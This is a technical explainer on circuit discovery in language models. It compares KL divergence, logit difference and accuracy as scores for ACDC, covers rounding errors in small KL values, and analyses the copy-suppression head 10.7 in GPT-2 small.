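With resample ablation, KL divergence did much better than the task score on both GPT-2 tasks and about as well on the docstring task. Some of this advantage is specific to ACDC. Conmy and colleagues also tested a method that ranks components by gradients, which did slightly better with the task score on all three tasks. On the indirect-object task, its area under the curve was 0.836 with the task score (logit difference) and 0.789 with KL divergence.

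ACDC can find a good circuit at one threshold even when its area over all thresholds is poor. According to the paper's abstract, ACDC selected 68 edges for the greater-than task, all of which were in the manual circuit. That run used the probability difference, whose area in the table is below 0.5.

### Why KL divergence was preferred, and what it costs

To compute a logit difference, the researcher must choose a wrong answer, which is easy in a sentence with two names but harder in ordinary text. KL divergence doesn't require this choice, so ACDC can use it for any next-token prediction task.

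Overshooting is a more serious problem. A circuit can outscore the full model by omitting harmful components, which here include the negative name movers. An algorithm that maximizes the logit difference is biased toward such circuits. When Conmy and colleagues selected edges this way on the indirect-object task, some of the resulting circuits reached logit differences above 15.

They also considered selecting edges so that the circuit matches the full model's logit difference, but found this unstable. Suppose the full model scores 4.1 and a head contributes 1.0. If the current circuit scores 5.0, removing the head reduces the error from 0.9 to 0.1, so the algorithm discards it. If the current circuit scores 4.1, removing the same head creates an error of 1.0, so the algorithm keeps it. In one early run the logit difference ranged between 1.5 and 5.0, wide enough for such reversals. KL divergence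 avoids them because its target, zero, is also its minimum.

The drawback, mentioned earlier, is that KL divergence also counts changes unrelated to the task. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head affects the model's output but doesn't help it choose between "Mary" and "John". Suppose the clean model gives "Mary" 0.72, "John" 0.08 and all tokens that are not names 0.20. If an ablation lowers both names' logits by 1, their probabilities become 0.54 and 0.06. The logit difference stays at 2.2, but the KL divergence is 0.095, which would be enough to keep an edge at the 0.0575 threshold.

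Well-chosen corrupted prompts reduce this drawback. The sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie should also be completed with a name, so a head that makes all names more likely should produce much the same output on both prompts. Resample ablation then changes little, so the head won't show up on any score. Zero ablation lacks this advantage because it removes the head's output entirely.

KL divergence does not take the correct answer into account, so a circuit selected by it still needs to be tested on the task. In a docstring run with a threshold of 0.095, ACDC kept 34 edges and closely reproduced the 37-edge manual circuit. But the ACDC circuit's average logit difference was −1.7, against 0.48 for the full model, so on its own it tended to favour a wrong argument. The manual circuit had a similar logit difference of −1.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 gave a circuit of 258 edges with a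 logit difference of 0.58.

### Probability, logit difference and accuracy

Zhang and Nanda compared scores using the reverse intervention. They gave GPT-2 small a corrupted prompt, restored one head's output from the clean prompt, and measured how much this recovered the clean answer. To corrupt a prompt, they replaced the repeated name with the other name. They counted a head as detected if its effect, averaged over 500 prompts, was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads.

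Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name movers using the logit difference and KL divergence, but missed one using the probability of the right answer. That probability averaged only 0.03 on the corrupted prompts and can't fall below zero, so restoring a harmful head could not have an average effect below −0.03. The cutoff for detection was −0.027, and the missed head had an effect of −0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both heads using this measure, though they still detected both using the logit difference.

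The choice of score also changed Zhang and Nanda's results on factual recall. They tested the hypothesis that a model retrieves a fact at the last token of its subject, such as the final token of "The Eiffel Tower", by restoring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL in groups of five. The evidence for the hypothesis looked much stronger when they measured effects by probability. The total effect at the last subject token was then 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens, compared with 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

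Changing the score did not make up for an unsuitable prompt. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they replaced the repeated name, but nearly every technique found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead. They recommend the logit difference, consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits, and advise against using probability.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploring a model from confirming a finding, and their warning about accuracy applies to exploration, which requires a continuous score. Even a continuous score can misrepresent how much each component contributes. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In their GPT-2 medium example, the rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and its probability around layer 17, although the logit difference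 changes more gradually.

They consider accuracy suitable for confirming a circuit, since the question is then whether the circuit gets the answers right. They still recommend computing several scores, because this takes little compute compared with running the model, and agreement between scores is stronger evidence than any one score. Comparing scores also helps catch cases where the logit difference rises only because the wrong answer's logit has fallen, which can happen when an intervention simply damages a model running on a corrupted prompt.

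### The prompts behind an average

ACDC applies its threshold to an average over prompts, which can hide failures on individual prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* tested the three manual circuits for such failures on a million pairs of prompts each, combining each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones.

| KL divergence from the full model | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
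|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 2.09 | 3.91 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 4.23 | 8.03 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 5.31 | 12.07 |

These averages are not comparable with the 0.44 that Conmy and colleagues found for the indirect-object circuit, because their corrupted prompts changed only the names, while here the object and place could also differ. The spread within each task is more informative. For the indirect-object circuit, the worst pair is more than five standard deviations above the mean.

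Looking at the worst pairs can suggest what a circuit lacks. In the indirect-object task, they often involve a kiss or a necklace, which might mean that heads outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs had the same corrupted prompt. It contained an argument called "file", which the circuit tended to predict even though the clean prompt didn't contain it.

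A high divergence doesn't always mean the circuit fails the task. The worst greater-than pairs combine a late starting year, such as one ending in 94, with a corrupted year ending in 01. Only five continuations are valid after 94, compared with 98 after 01. If the model spread its probability equally over the valid numbers and the circuit followed the corrupted year completely, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or 2.98 nats. For a clean year ending in 17, it would be 0.18 nats. The circuit's top answer matched the full model's in all ten of the worst greater-than pairs, so accuracy relative to the model would have shown no damage on them.

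High percentiles are easier to estimate than the maximum, which can keep rising as the sample grows. With 1,049 independent pairs, the sixth-largest divergence has a 95 per cent chance of being at or above the true 99th percentile. This holds for any distribution, because it depends only on how many sampled pairs fall above that percentile.

### How much depends on the type of ablation

On the indirect-object task, switching from resample to zero ablation reduced ACDC's area under the curve from 0.869 to 0.539, close to random selection. But zero ablation was better in two tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, so that the correct circuits were certain. There it recovered both circuits perfectly, while resample ablation scored 0.679 and 0.200. (These models don't output probabilities, so Conmy and colleagues used a distance from the right output instead of KL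 divergence.)

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that scores for finished circuits are also sensitive to the ablation used. A KL divergence therefore depends on both the circuit and the ablation, so two circuits can be compared only under the same ablation.

Li and Janson's optimal ablation is an attempt to remove some of this arbitrariness. For each component, they look for the constant a that minimizes the average divergence from the clean output:

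a* = argmin over a of the mean of KL(P‖Q_a)

Here Q_a is the ablated distribution when the component always outputs a. Zero and the component's mean output are both constants, so neither can do less damage than the best constant on the same prompts. Resampling from unrelated prompts amounts to picking constants at random, so its average damage can't be lower than the best constant's either.

Optimal ablation gives a conservative estimate of how much a component's information matters. In Li and Janson's experiment on GPT-2 small, described earlier, the best constant removed most of the divergence that resample ablation had caused. The average divergence under resample ablation was 0.056, close to ACDC's indirect-object threshold of 0.0575. The two experiments ablate different things, but the comparison suggests that ACDC could keep an edge mainly because the substitute value introduces a wrong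 name. The drawbacks of optimal ablation are that it needs a separate search for every component and that the component may never produce the chosen constant in normal use.

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that the problem persists in newer work. They used ACDC with resample ablation on five Pythia models. In their task, a sequence of words repeats and the model has to copy the word that came next the first time. They took a core of edges common to all sets of prompts and added the edges that ACDC found for only one set. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, these additions raised accuracy on that set by 76 percentage points under resample ablation, 14 under mean ablation and less than one under zero ablation. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence about the edges, because zero ablation left the larger models near chance whatever edges they kept.

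A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which edges the evaluation keeps. Some evaluations keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. Compared with keeping only the selected edges, this raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4b.

### Random edges, repeated runs and other tasks

A search over thousands of edges may find something that looks like a circuit even when none exists. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running ACDC and two alternative methods on networks with scrambled weights. All three methods reached a much lower divergence on the trained network, but the two alternatives also lowered the divergence somewhat on the scrambled one, which suggests that they are more prone to finding circuits that aren't there.

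Bayat Makou and colleagues used a broader set of checks. They built prompts with words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times per condition on each model, producing 75 circuits. ACDC selected edges by KL divergence at the final prompt position. The researchers then measured each circuit's KL divergence, accuracy and size, as well as the model's accuracy without the circuit.

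The divergences ranged from 0.21 to 0.71. In all but the smallest model, every circuit recovered at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy on its own prompts. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to below 0.5 per cent in the other six. An accuracy of zero doesn't show whether the model has become unsure or confidently wrong.

Each circuit also outperformed 100 random sets of the same number of edges. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the random edges did not have to connect, and a sparse random set may contain few complete paths from input to output. The control rules out the idea that any few thousand edges would work, but it doesn't show that only the selected edges would.

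Repeated runs of ACDC often select different edges. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same frequency band. Yet circuits from different runs performed almost equally well on each other's test prompts, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. One would expect this if the model has several routes for the same information and ACDC keeps whichever happen to survive. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. They also tracked the probability of the right token through the layers. With only the edges common to all five kinds of prompt, the final probability was 72 to 107 per cent of the full circuit's value, which supports the view that the different circuits share one mechanism.

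A circuit can beat random controls without being specific to its task, as in the experiments by Li and Subramani described earlier. They used six tasks, including the indirect-object task, addition and school science questions, and five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They extracted each circuit using 1,000 prompts and measured accuracy on 200 others after zero ablation. For each task, they measured the damage done by ablating its own circuit and subtracted the average damage done by ablating the other five tasks' circuits. A large difference would mean the circuit is specific to its task.

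For circuits of attention heads and MLP layers, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another, largely because the circuits share components, especially MLP layers. With the first method, circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56 per cent of their combined components, while circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23 per cent. Li and Subramani scored the damage by accuracy, so they could have missed changes in the other tasks' probabilities that KL divergence would detect.

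Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, since ablating a task's own neurons damaged performance on it far more than ablating another task's neurons. But these circuits varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from the units that appeared in at least half of its single-prompt circuits. These shared units made up a median of 78 to 89 per cent of a single prompt's circuit when the units were heads and MLP layers, but only about 4 per cent when they were neurons.

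## Rounding errors in small KL scores

Ablating most of the edges that ACDC tests hardly changes a model's output. In one test on GPT-2 small, more than half of the edges produced a KL divergence below a millionth of a nat when ablated one at a time. Standard software can return badly wrong values for divergences this small, including negative ones. In a November 2026 preprint, Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens in PyTorch and how it affects the scores of circuit edges.

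### Why the usual formula fails

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven significant digits, and the 64-bit format FP64 keeps about sixteen. Of the two 16-bit formats, FP16 keeps about three, and BF16 keeps slightly fewer but covers a wider range. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, their rounding errors remain, and these can be large relative to the sum even though each is small relative to its own term.

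The formula for KL divergence does this whenever two distributions are close. Suppose an ablation multiplies the probability of each token x by 1 + d(x), where d(x) is small. The log ratio of clean to ablated probability is then about −d(x) + d(x)²/2, so

KL(P‖Q) ≈ −Σ P(x) · d(x) + ½ Σ P(x) · d(x)²

The first sum is exactly zero because both distributions add up to one. The divergence is therefore of order d², but the computer has to add positive and negative terms of order d to compute it.

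If P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.5005, 0.4995), d is 0.001 for one token and −0.001 for the other. The two terms of the divergence are −0.00049975 and 0.00050025, each about a thousand times larger than their sum of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The logarithms used to compute them are close to −0.69, and rounding each one to FP32 can change it by 3 × 10⁻⁸. Together these errors can reach 6 × 10⁻⁸, or 12 per cent of the result. If d were ten times smaller, the divergence would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁹, but the possible error would stay the same, at twelve times the true value.

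Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two exponential distributions, which describe waiting times for events that occur at a constant rate. For rates of 1 and 1.0001, the divergence is r − 1 − ln r, where r = 1.0001 is the ratio of the rates. The true value is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. In FP32, however, r − ln r rounds from 1.000000005 to 1, so the code subtracts 1 and returns exactly 0, even though the distributions differ.

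They repeated the comparison on millions of pairs from simple families such as the normal and exponential distributions. At a true divergence of around 10⁻⁷, 86 per cent of the FP32 values were off by at least 1 per cent, and at much smaller divergences about three in ten were negative. FP16 had a similar error rate at a true divergence of around 10⁻³. In *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, Amos (2026) derives the same cancellation for softmax outputs, the distributions that matter in an ablation.

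### Scoring the edges one at a time

For the test on circuits, Yang and colleagues used auto-circuit, an open-source library that includes a version of ACDC. Their only change was to restore each edge after scoring it, so that no score depended on earlier decisions. They ran the indirect-object and greater-than tasks on GPT-2 small, the indirect-object task on the larger GPT-2 medium, and the docstring task on the same kind of four-layer model as before. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the library's count, and the docstring model has 1,281. GPT-2 medium has 231,877, of which they scored a random sample of 29,999.

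For each edge, they stored the clean and ablated logits at the last token and computed the divergence with the library's code, in the same precision as the model. They then recomputed it in FP64 from the same logits as a reference, so any discrepancy comes from the KL calculation itself. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or differed from the reference by more than 10 per cent. The percentages below exclude the few edges whose reference was exactly zero.

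| Task and model | Precision | Wrong scores | Negative scores | Top 1,000 edges recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | FP32 | 19.3% | 1,449 | 100% |
| | FP16 | 81.4% | 3 | 96.3% |
| | BF16 | 2.5% | 3 | 84.9% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | FP32 | 45.8% | 3,271 | 100% |
| | FP16 | 6.8% | 2 | 69.8% |
| Docstring, four-layer model | FP32 | 2.4% | 0 | 100% |
| | FP16 | 54.2% | 10 | 95.9% |
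| Indirect object, GPT-2 medium | FP32 | 58.8% | 4,401 | 100% |
| | FP16 | 81.1% | 338 | 37.5% |

In FP32, 19 to 59 per cent of the scores were wrong in the three GPT-2 settings, but the errors were all in small scores, and the 1,000 highest-scoring edges were always correct. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, at least 97 per cent of the scores below 10⁻⁸ were wrong, compared with 9 per cent of those between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ and none of those above 10⁻⁶. GPT-2 medium had a larger share of wrong scores because its scores were smaller, with a median of 3 × 10⁻⁸ compared with 9 × 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 small. The docstring model, with a median of 2 × 10⁻⁴, was almost unaffected.

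These errors change a circuit only if the threshold is very low. At a threshold of 10⁻⁶, they reversed the decision on 84 edges for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 25 for the greater-than task and 23 in GPT-2 medium. At 10⁻⁴ and above, they reversed none. The ACDC runs in the previous section used thresholds of 0.00025 or more, so these errors should hardly affect them in FP32. They should also hardly affect Li and Janson's ablations of whole heads and MLP layers, whose average divergences were far above 10⁻⁶. But the library's FP32 scores are not reliable enough to rank the weakest edges or to count how many edges have almost no effect.

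### Half precision is a bigger problem

Researchers often run models in 16-bit formats to save memory and time, but in these formats rounding errors affect even the important edges. On GPT-2 medium in FP16, the library recovered only 38 per cent of the top 1,000 edges. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, it misclassified 9,829 of the 29,999 edges. On GPT-2 small, its FP16 scores were wrong for 341 of the 739 edges in the published indirect-object circuit.

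The share of wrong scores is a poor guide to how many of the top edges are lost. For the greater-than task in FP16, 7 per cent of the scores were wrong, but 30 per cent of the top 1,000 edges were missing. A score can be 9 per cent off and still count as right, and an error of that size can reorder edges with similar scores.

In ACDC, rounding can also hide a rise as small as the threshold once the total divergence has grown. FP16 numbers near 0.29, the divergence of the Pythia-410m circuit described earlier, are about 0.00024 apart, which is roughly that circuit's threshold.

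KL scores from a model run in half precision are unreliable even if the KL is calculated exactly, because the model's own arithmetic adds noise. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the median reference score was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ in FP16 but only 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ in FP32, so most of the typical FP16 score came from rounding inside the model rather than from the ablation. Even with the KL computed in FP64, the correlation between the FP16 and FP32 rankings of edges was only 0.63 on both GPT-2 small tasks and 0.39 on GPT-2 medium, where 1 would mean the same order. For weak edges, running the model in FP32 matters more than the choice of KL formula.

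Reducing precision further can damage the whole search. *PAHQ* (2025) reports that rounding all of the model's weights and activations from 32 to 8 bits significantly reduced ACDC's area under the curve on the indirect-object task.

Yang and colleagues also ran ACDC in its normal form on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, computing KL divergence with the library's method and two more accurate ones. The more accurate methods barely brought the half-precision circuits closer to the FP32 circuit, with at most 3.3 per cent more edges in agreement. They disagreed with each other on as many edges as either did with the library, because one reversed decision alters all later ones. In BF16 with thresholds of 10⁻⁴ or less, ACDC kept over 99.9 per cent of edges with every method. The edge-by-edge results show that the scores are wrong, but they are not evidence that fixing the scores would give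 a better circuit.

The experiment was also small. Each setting used one batch of 64 or 128 prompts and a single run, and only one setting used BF16. The suggestion that the error affects larger models more is based on one pair of models and one task. Amos's analysis supports the explanation of the error but does not test how often the error affects circuits.

### Why clamping does not help

PyTorch users have reported negative divergences for years. In the forum thread *KL divergence negative with AMP*, a user found them in over 40 per cent of cases when some of the calculation ran in 16 bits, and in under 1 per cent otherwise. The usual advice, given by a contributor in *Torch.nn.functional.kl_div doesn't work as expected*, is to clamp negative results to zero. Auto-circuit's module for measuring circuits also does this.

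Clamping negative scores to zero removes the clearest sign of rounding error but leaves most of the errors in place. In the FP32 test on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, about 6,300 scores were wrong and only 1,449 of them were negative, so clamping would leave about 4,800 wrong scores unchanged. The clamped scores would still be wrong, because the true values are above zero. Clamping also raises any average that includes negative scores, while the positive errors remain.

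Higher precision helps only if it is applied before the softmax. According to PyTorch's documentation, its KL function takes probabilities or their logarithms, not logits, so any rounding in the softmax happens before the function is called. Once each probability has its own rounding error, the two distributions may no longer sum to exactly the same total, in which case the first-order terms don't cancel even in exact arithmetic.

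Yang and colleagues showed this by comparing the open language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a copy compressed to 8 bits. The true mean divergence over 16,384 tokens of text was 0.00045 nats. In FP16, PyTorch's mean was 19 per cent too low, and its values were negative for 30 per cent of tokens. When they substituted a function that gives the correctly rounded answer for the probabilities it receives, the mean was 16.5 per cent too high, and the values for 98.8 per cent of tokens were still off by at least 1 per cent. The FP16 softmax had already turned about 38 per cent of the probabilities into zeros, and no later calculation could restore them.

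The function's default setting causes a separate error by averaging over the vocabulary as well as the prompts. According to the documentation, the result is not the true KL divergence. For this model, which has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the default setting returned exactly zero in FP16.

### Computing the divergence from logits

The remedy is to work from the differences between logits, and to rearrange the sum so that the large terms never enter it. Amos gives one version:

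1. For each token, subtract the clean logit from the ablated logit. Then subtract the average of these differences, weighted by the clean probabilities, from each of them to get u(x). This is harmless because shifting every logit by the same amount doesn't change the softmax.
2. Compute s(x) = u(x) − ln Σ P(y) · e^u(y), with the sum over all tokens y. This equals the log ratio of ablated to clean probability, ln(Q(x)/P(x)), but avoids subtracting two rounded logarithms.
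3. Add up P(x) · (e^s(x) − 1 − s(x)) over all tokens.

The result is the KL divergence because P(x) · e^s(x) equals Q(x). The first two parts of step 3 therefore sum to 1 − 1 = 0, and the third is the usual formula. No term can be negative, since e^s is never less than 1 + s, so terms for different tokens can't cancel. In the two-token example, both terms are about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and their sum is 5 × 10⁻⁷. When s is near zero, the software has to evaluate e^s − 1 − s as the series s²/2 + s³/6 + …, because subtracting directly would bring the cancellation back. The logarithm in step 2 needs similar care.

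Yang and colleagues use a different arrangement of the same idea and evaluate it in FP64. On the circuit edges, none of this version's scores were wrong in FP32 and at most 0.02 per cent were wrong in FP16. On the Qwen comparison, it matched the rounded reference on every token. It is closely related to the correction in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026), which found that standard code can produce a training signal even when two models have identical logits.

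Amos shows that his logit-based version can overflow when the distributions are far apart, so code that scores both weak and strong edges needs a fallback for the strong ones. His version also can't recover a difference lost to rounding. For example, if the clean logits are 0 and 2⁻²⁵ and the ablated logits are both 1, the distributions differ slightly, but FP32 rounds both logit differences to 1, so the computed divergence is zero.

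Converting the logits to FP64 before the softmax and then using the ordinary formula is simpler and often good enough for evaluating ablations. When Yang and colleagues compared different ways of running the same Qwen model, this method agreed with their reference to within one part in a million, even for divergences below 10⁻¹⁰. On a GPU with FP32 logits, it took 1.2 to 2.6 times as long as the standard FP32 calculation, while their unoptimized logits method took 3 to 10 times as long.

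## Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small, a head whose removal raises a task score

Attention head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) is one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. It lowers the logit of the right name, so ablating it raises the logit difference. The head looks harmful by that score, but McDougall and colleagues found that it lowers the model's log loss on ordinary text. They call its main function copy suppression, because it makes the model less likely to repeat a word that earlier layers are predicting.

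### How the head works

The prompt "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". Copy suppression takes three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, here a second "love".
2. At the word "and", head 10.7 attends to the earlier position of the word that the model is currently predicting, which is "love".
3. The head adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love". "War" and every other token gain probability.

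In the indirect-object task, earlier layers copy the right answer, "Mary". Head 10.7 suppresses it too, but not enough to change the top answer. The head also suppresses the correct next token when a random sequence of tokens repeats.

Suppose the clean model gives the suppressed word a probability of 0.2, and removing the head raises that word's logit by 1. Its probability becomes 0.405, and the KL divergence is 0.095 nats whether or not the word is right. Log loss rises by 0.295 if the word is wrong, like "love", and falls by 0.705 if it is right, like "Mary". Removing the head raises the average log loss only if such words are right less than 29.5 per cent of the time.

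### Evidence from text and from the weights

McDougall and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data, and mean-ablated the head's effect. The 5 per cent of predictions where this raised the loss most accounted for half of the head's benefit. In 80 per cent of a sample of these predictions, they could identify all three steps of copy suppression. The earlier layers had a word from the text among their ten most likely predictions, the head attended to that word more than to almost any other, and the word was among the ten that the head suppressed most. In one example, "picked easy-to-guess Adobe" continues with "passwords", and the head suppresses the prediction of a second "Adobe".

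That sample covers only the cases where the head helps most, so they also analysed its weights, which are the same for every text. They calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended only to a given token. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, that token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, it would attend most to an earlier copy of the same token.

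On real inputs, which are messier than these idealized ones, the head also uses information that the three-step account leaves out. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of each strongly attended token's vector that identifies the token, the head's attention to those tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21.

### Where the 76.9 per cent comes from

McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9 per cent of the head's effect. The figure concerns the head's direct effect, meaning what it adds to the final logits without passing through later components. Ablating the direct effect raised log loss by 0.0102 nats, compared with 0.0016 for the indirect paths. They computed the figure from KL divergence on OpenWebText:

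1. Record the clean model's output probabilities.
2. Replace the head's direct effect with its mean, and average the KL divergence from the clean to the ablated distribution.
3. Restore a stripped-down version of the head. It reads only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly, and it keeps only the part of its output that lowers each token's own logit. Means replace everything else.
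4. Average the KL divergence from the clean distribution again, divide it by the average from step 2, and subtract the result from 1.

The stripped-down head left 23.1 per cent of the divergence that full ablation caused, so it preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect. Restricting only what the head reads preserved 95.2 per cent, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1 per cent. On the 1 per cent of predictions that full ablation changed most, the stripped-down head preserved 88.1 per cent of the effect.

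The result depends heavily on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues used the net change in log loss instead of KL divergence, the stripped-down head preserved 82 per cent of the effect. With the average absolute change in log loss, it preserved 45 per cent. Increases and decreases in loss cancel in the net change, and there are many of both because the head harms almost as many predictions as it helps.

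Part of the gap between 76.9 and 45 per cent probably arises because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in log probability. If the missing part of the effect had the same pattern as the whole, the remaining 23.1 per cent of the divergence would correspond to about 48 per cent of the change in log probability, since 0.48² is about 0.23. The stripped-down head would then preserve about 52 per cent of the effect on log probability.

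Another cause, according to McDougall and colleagues, is that KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose an ablation halves the probability of the right token from 0.001 to 0.0005, and the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities. Log loss rises by 0.693 nats, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0002 nats.

The 76.9 per cent figure should also be judged against a baseline above zero, because the same restrictions preserved more than half of the divergence for many other heads in the last three layers, although head 10.7 scored highest. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues computed the head's attention only from how strongly the model was predicting each token. This preserved 25 per cent of the effect, or 61 per cent after they grouped related words and fitted two adjustments for each token. There is good evidence that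 copy suppression is the head's main role, but the 76.9 per cent figure applies only to one measure and one way of simplifying the head.

### Does the head improve calibration?

McDougall and colleagues also claim that the head improves the model's calibration. They support this with two measurements in an appendix, neither of which is an ECE or a Brier score.

The first measure is the entropy of the final output, compared with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lower entropy, but head 10.7 raises it, making the model less confident. Entropy doesn't depend on the correct answers, so this result can't show whether the lower confidence matches the model's accuracy better.

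The second is an overconfidence score that McDougall and colleagues devised. They plotted accuracy against predicted probability, subtracted the line for perfect calibration, and measured how closely the remaining curve resembled the curve for a model that is always certain. The score is 1 for such a model and 0 for a perfectly calibrated one. Unlike the ECE, it has a sign, so overconfidence at some probabilities can cancel underconfidence at others. They do not state which text they used to compute it.

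The paper also describes this result inconsistently. According to the chart's caption, head 10.7 reduces overconfidence, so removing it should make the model more overconfident. But according to the accompanying text, removing it turns an overconfident model into an underconfident one. The caption fits better with the entropy result and the mechanism.

The rise in log loss of about 0.01 nats is firmer evidence that the head improves predictions, but log loss reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Measuring ECE before and after the ablation would show whether the head brings confidence closer to accuracy. It would not show whether the head lowers confidence on predictions that are more likely to be wrong, because lowering confidence uniformly could also reduce the ECE of an overconfident model.

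Splitting the Brier score into its three parts could distinguish these possibilities. If head 10.7 suppresses right and wrong copies equally, its benefit should appear mainly in the reliability term, and recalibrating the ablated model should recover most of that benefit. If it suppresses wrong copies more than right ones, the ablation should also reduce resolution. The multiclass score would suit this test better, because removing the head can change which word ranks first. McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a side effect rather than the reason such heads form.

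### Self-repair after an ablation

Later components sometimes compensate for an ablation, an effect called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it by comparing a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the change in that logit after the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3.

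Copy suppression is one cause of self-repair. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers in the indirect-object task, the right name was no longer strongly predicted, so the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had less to suppress. These two heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. Other heads contributed by starting to copy the name.

Head 11.10 also backs up head 10.7. If head 10.7 doesn't suppress a copied word, the word is still strongly predicted in the next layer, and head 11.10 suppresses it more. McDougall and colleagues ablated only the influence of head 10.7 on later components, which raised log loss by 0.0016 nats. When they left its influence on head 11.10 intact, the rise halved to 0.0008, but the KL divergence hardly changed.

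Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text as well, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They resample-ablated one head at a time, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes a model compensated for more than the head's original effect and did better without the head.

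When a head is ablated, LayerNorm restores perhaps 30 per cent of the lost direct effect, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as rough. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its overall size. Ablation usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining contributions, which has an effect like lowering the temperature. An increase of 2 per cent would add 0.3 to a logit of 15.

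Self-repair can reduce KL divergence by a larger proportion than it reduces the change in a logit. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.5 and only its logit changes. If the logit falls by 0.5 without self-repair, the divergence is 0.031 nats. If self-repair limits the fall to 0.2, the divergence is 0.005 nats. Self-repair has removed 60 per cent of the change in the logit but 84 per cent of the divergence. Accuracy would not change in either case if the right token stayed in first place. If self-repair restores the right token's logit but disturbs other tokens, KL divergence can still reveal the change, though accuracy and the logit difference may both miss it.

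Researchers can measure a head's contribution without this compensation by ablating only its direct effect, as McDougall and colleagues did for the 76.9 per cent figure. Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair is usually too incomplete to make a circuit search miss the most important components, but may cause errors about borderline ones.

### Suppressing heads in newer models

The 2023 account of head 10.7 applies only partly to larger models. In the 2024 version of their paper, McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On the indirect-object task, these models had no clear division between heads that make the right name more likely and heads that make it less likely.

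Suppression can also help a model do its task. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studies how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct list several answers to a question, such as three cities in a country. Both models first raise the logits of all the answers, including those already given. In late layers, attention lowers the logits of the answers already given, and the MLP layers amplify this suppression. Removing it should lower the score on this task, since a repeated answer is wrong.

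*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) uses the indirect-object task to study how suppression develops during the training of three Pythia models. Early in training, the models wrongly prefer the repeated name. The smallest model's accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 0.317 while its log loss on ordinary text kept improving. Heads that copy the repeated name were already active by then, but the head that later suppresses it had almost no effect.

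| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| The same, with the suppressing head's final weights | 0.849 | 1.876 | 0.984 |
| Fall in the trained model's logit difference without the head | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Trained model's accuracy without the head | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Unlike head 10.7, these heads suppress the wrong name, so ablating them lowers the logit difference. In Pythia-1B, accuracy was still 0.99 after the ablation, so accuracy alone would have given little sign that the head mattered.

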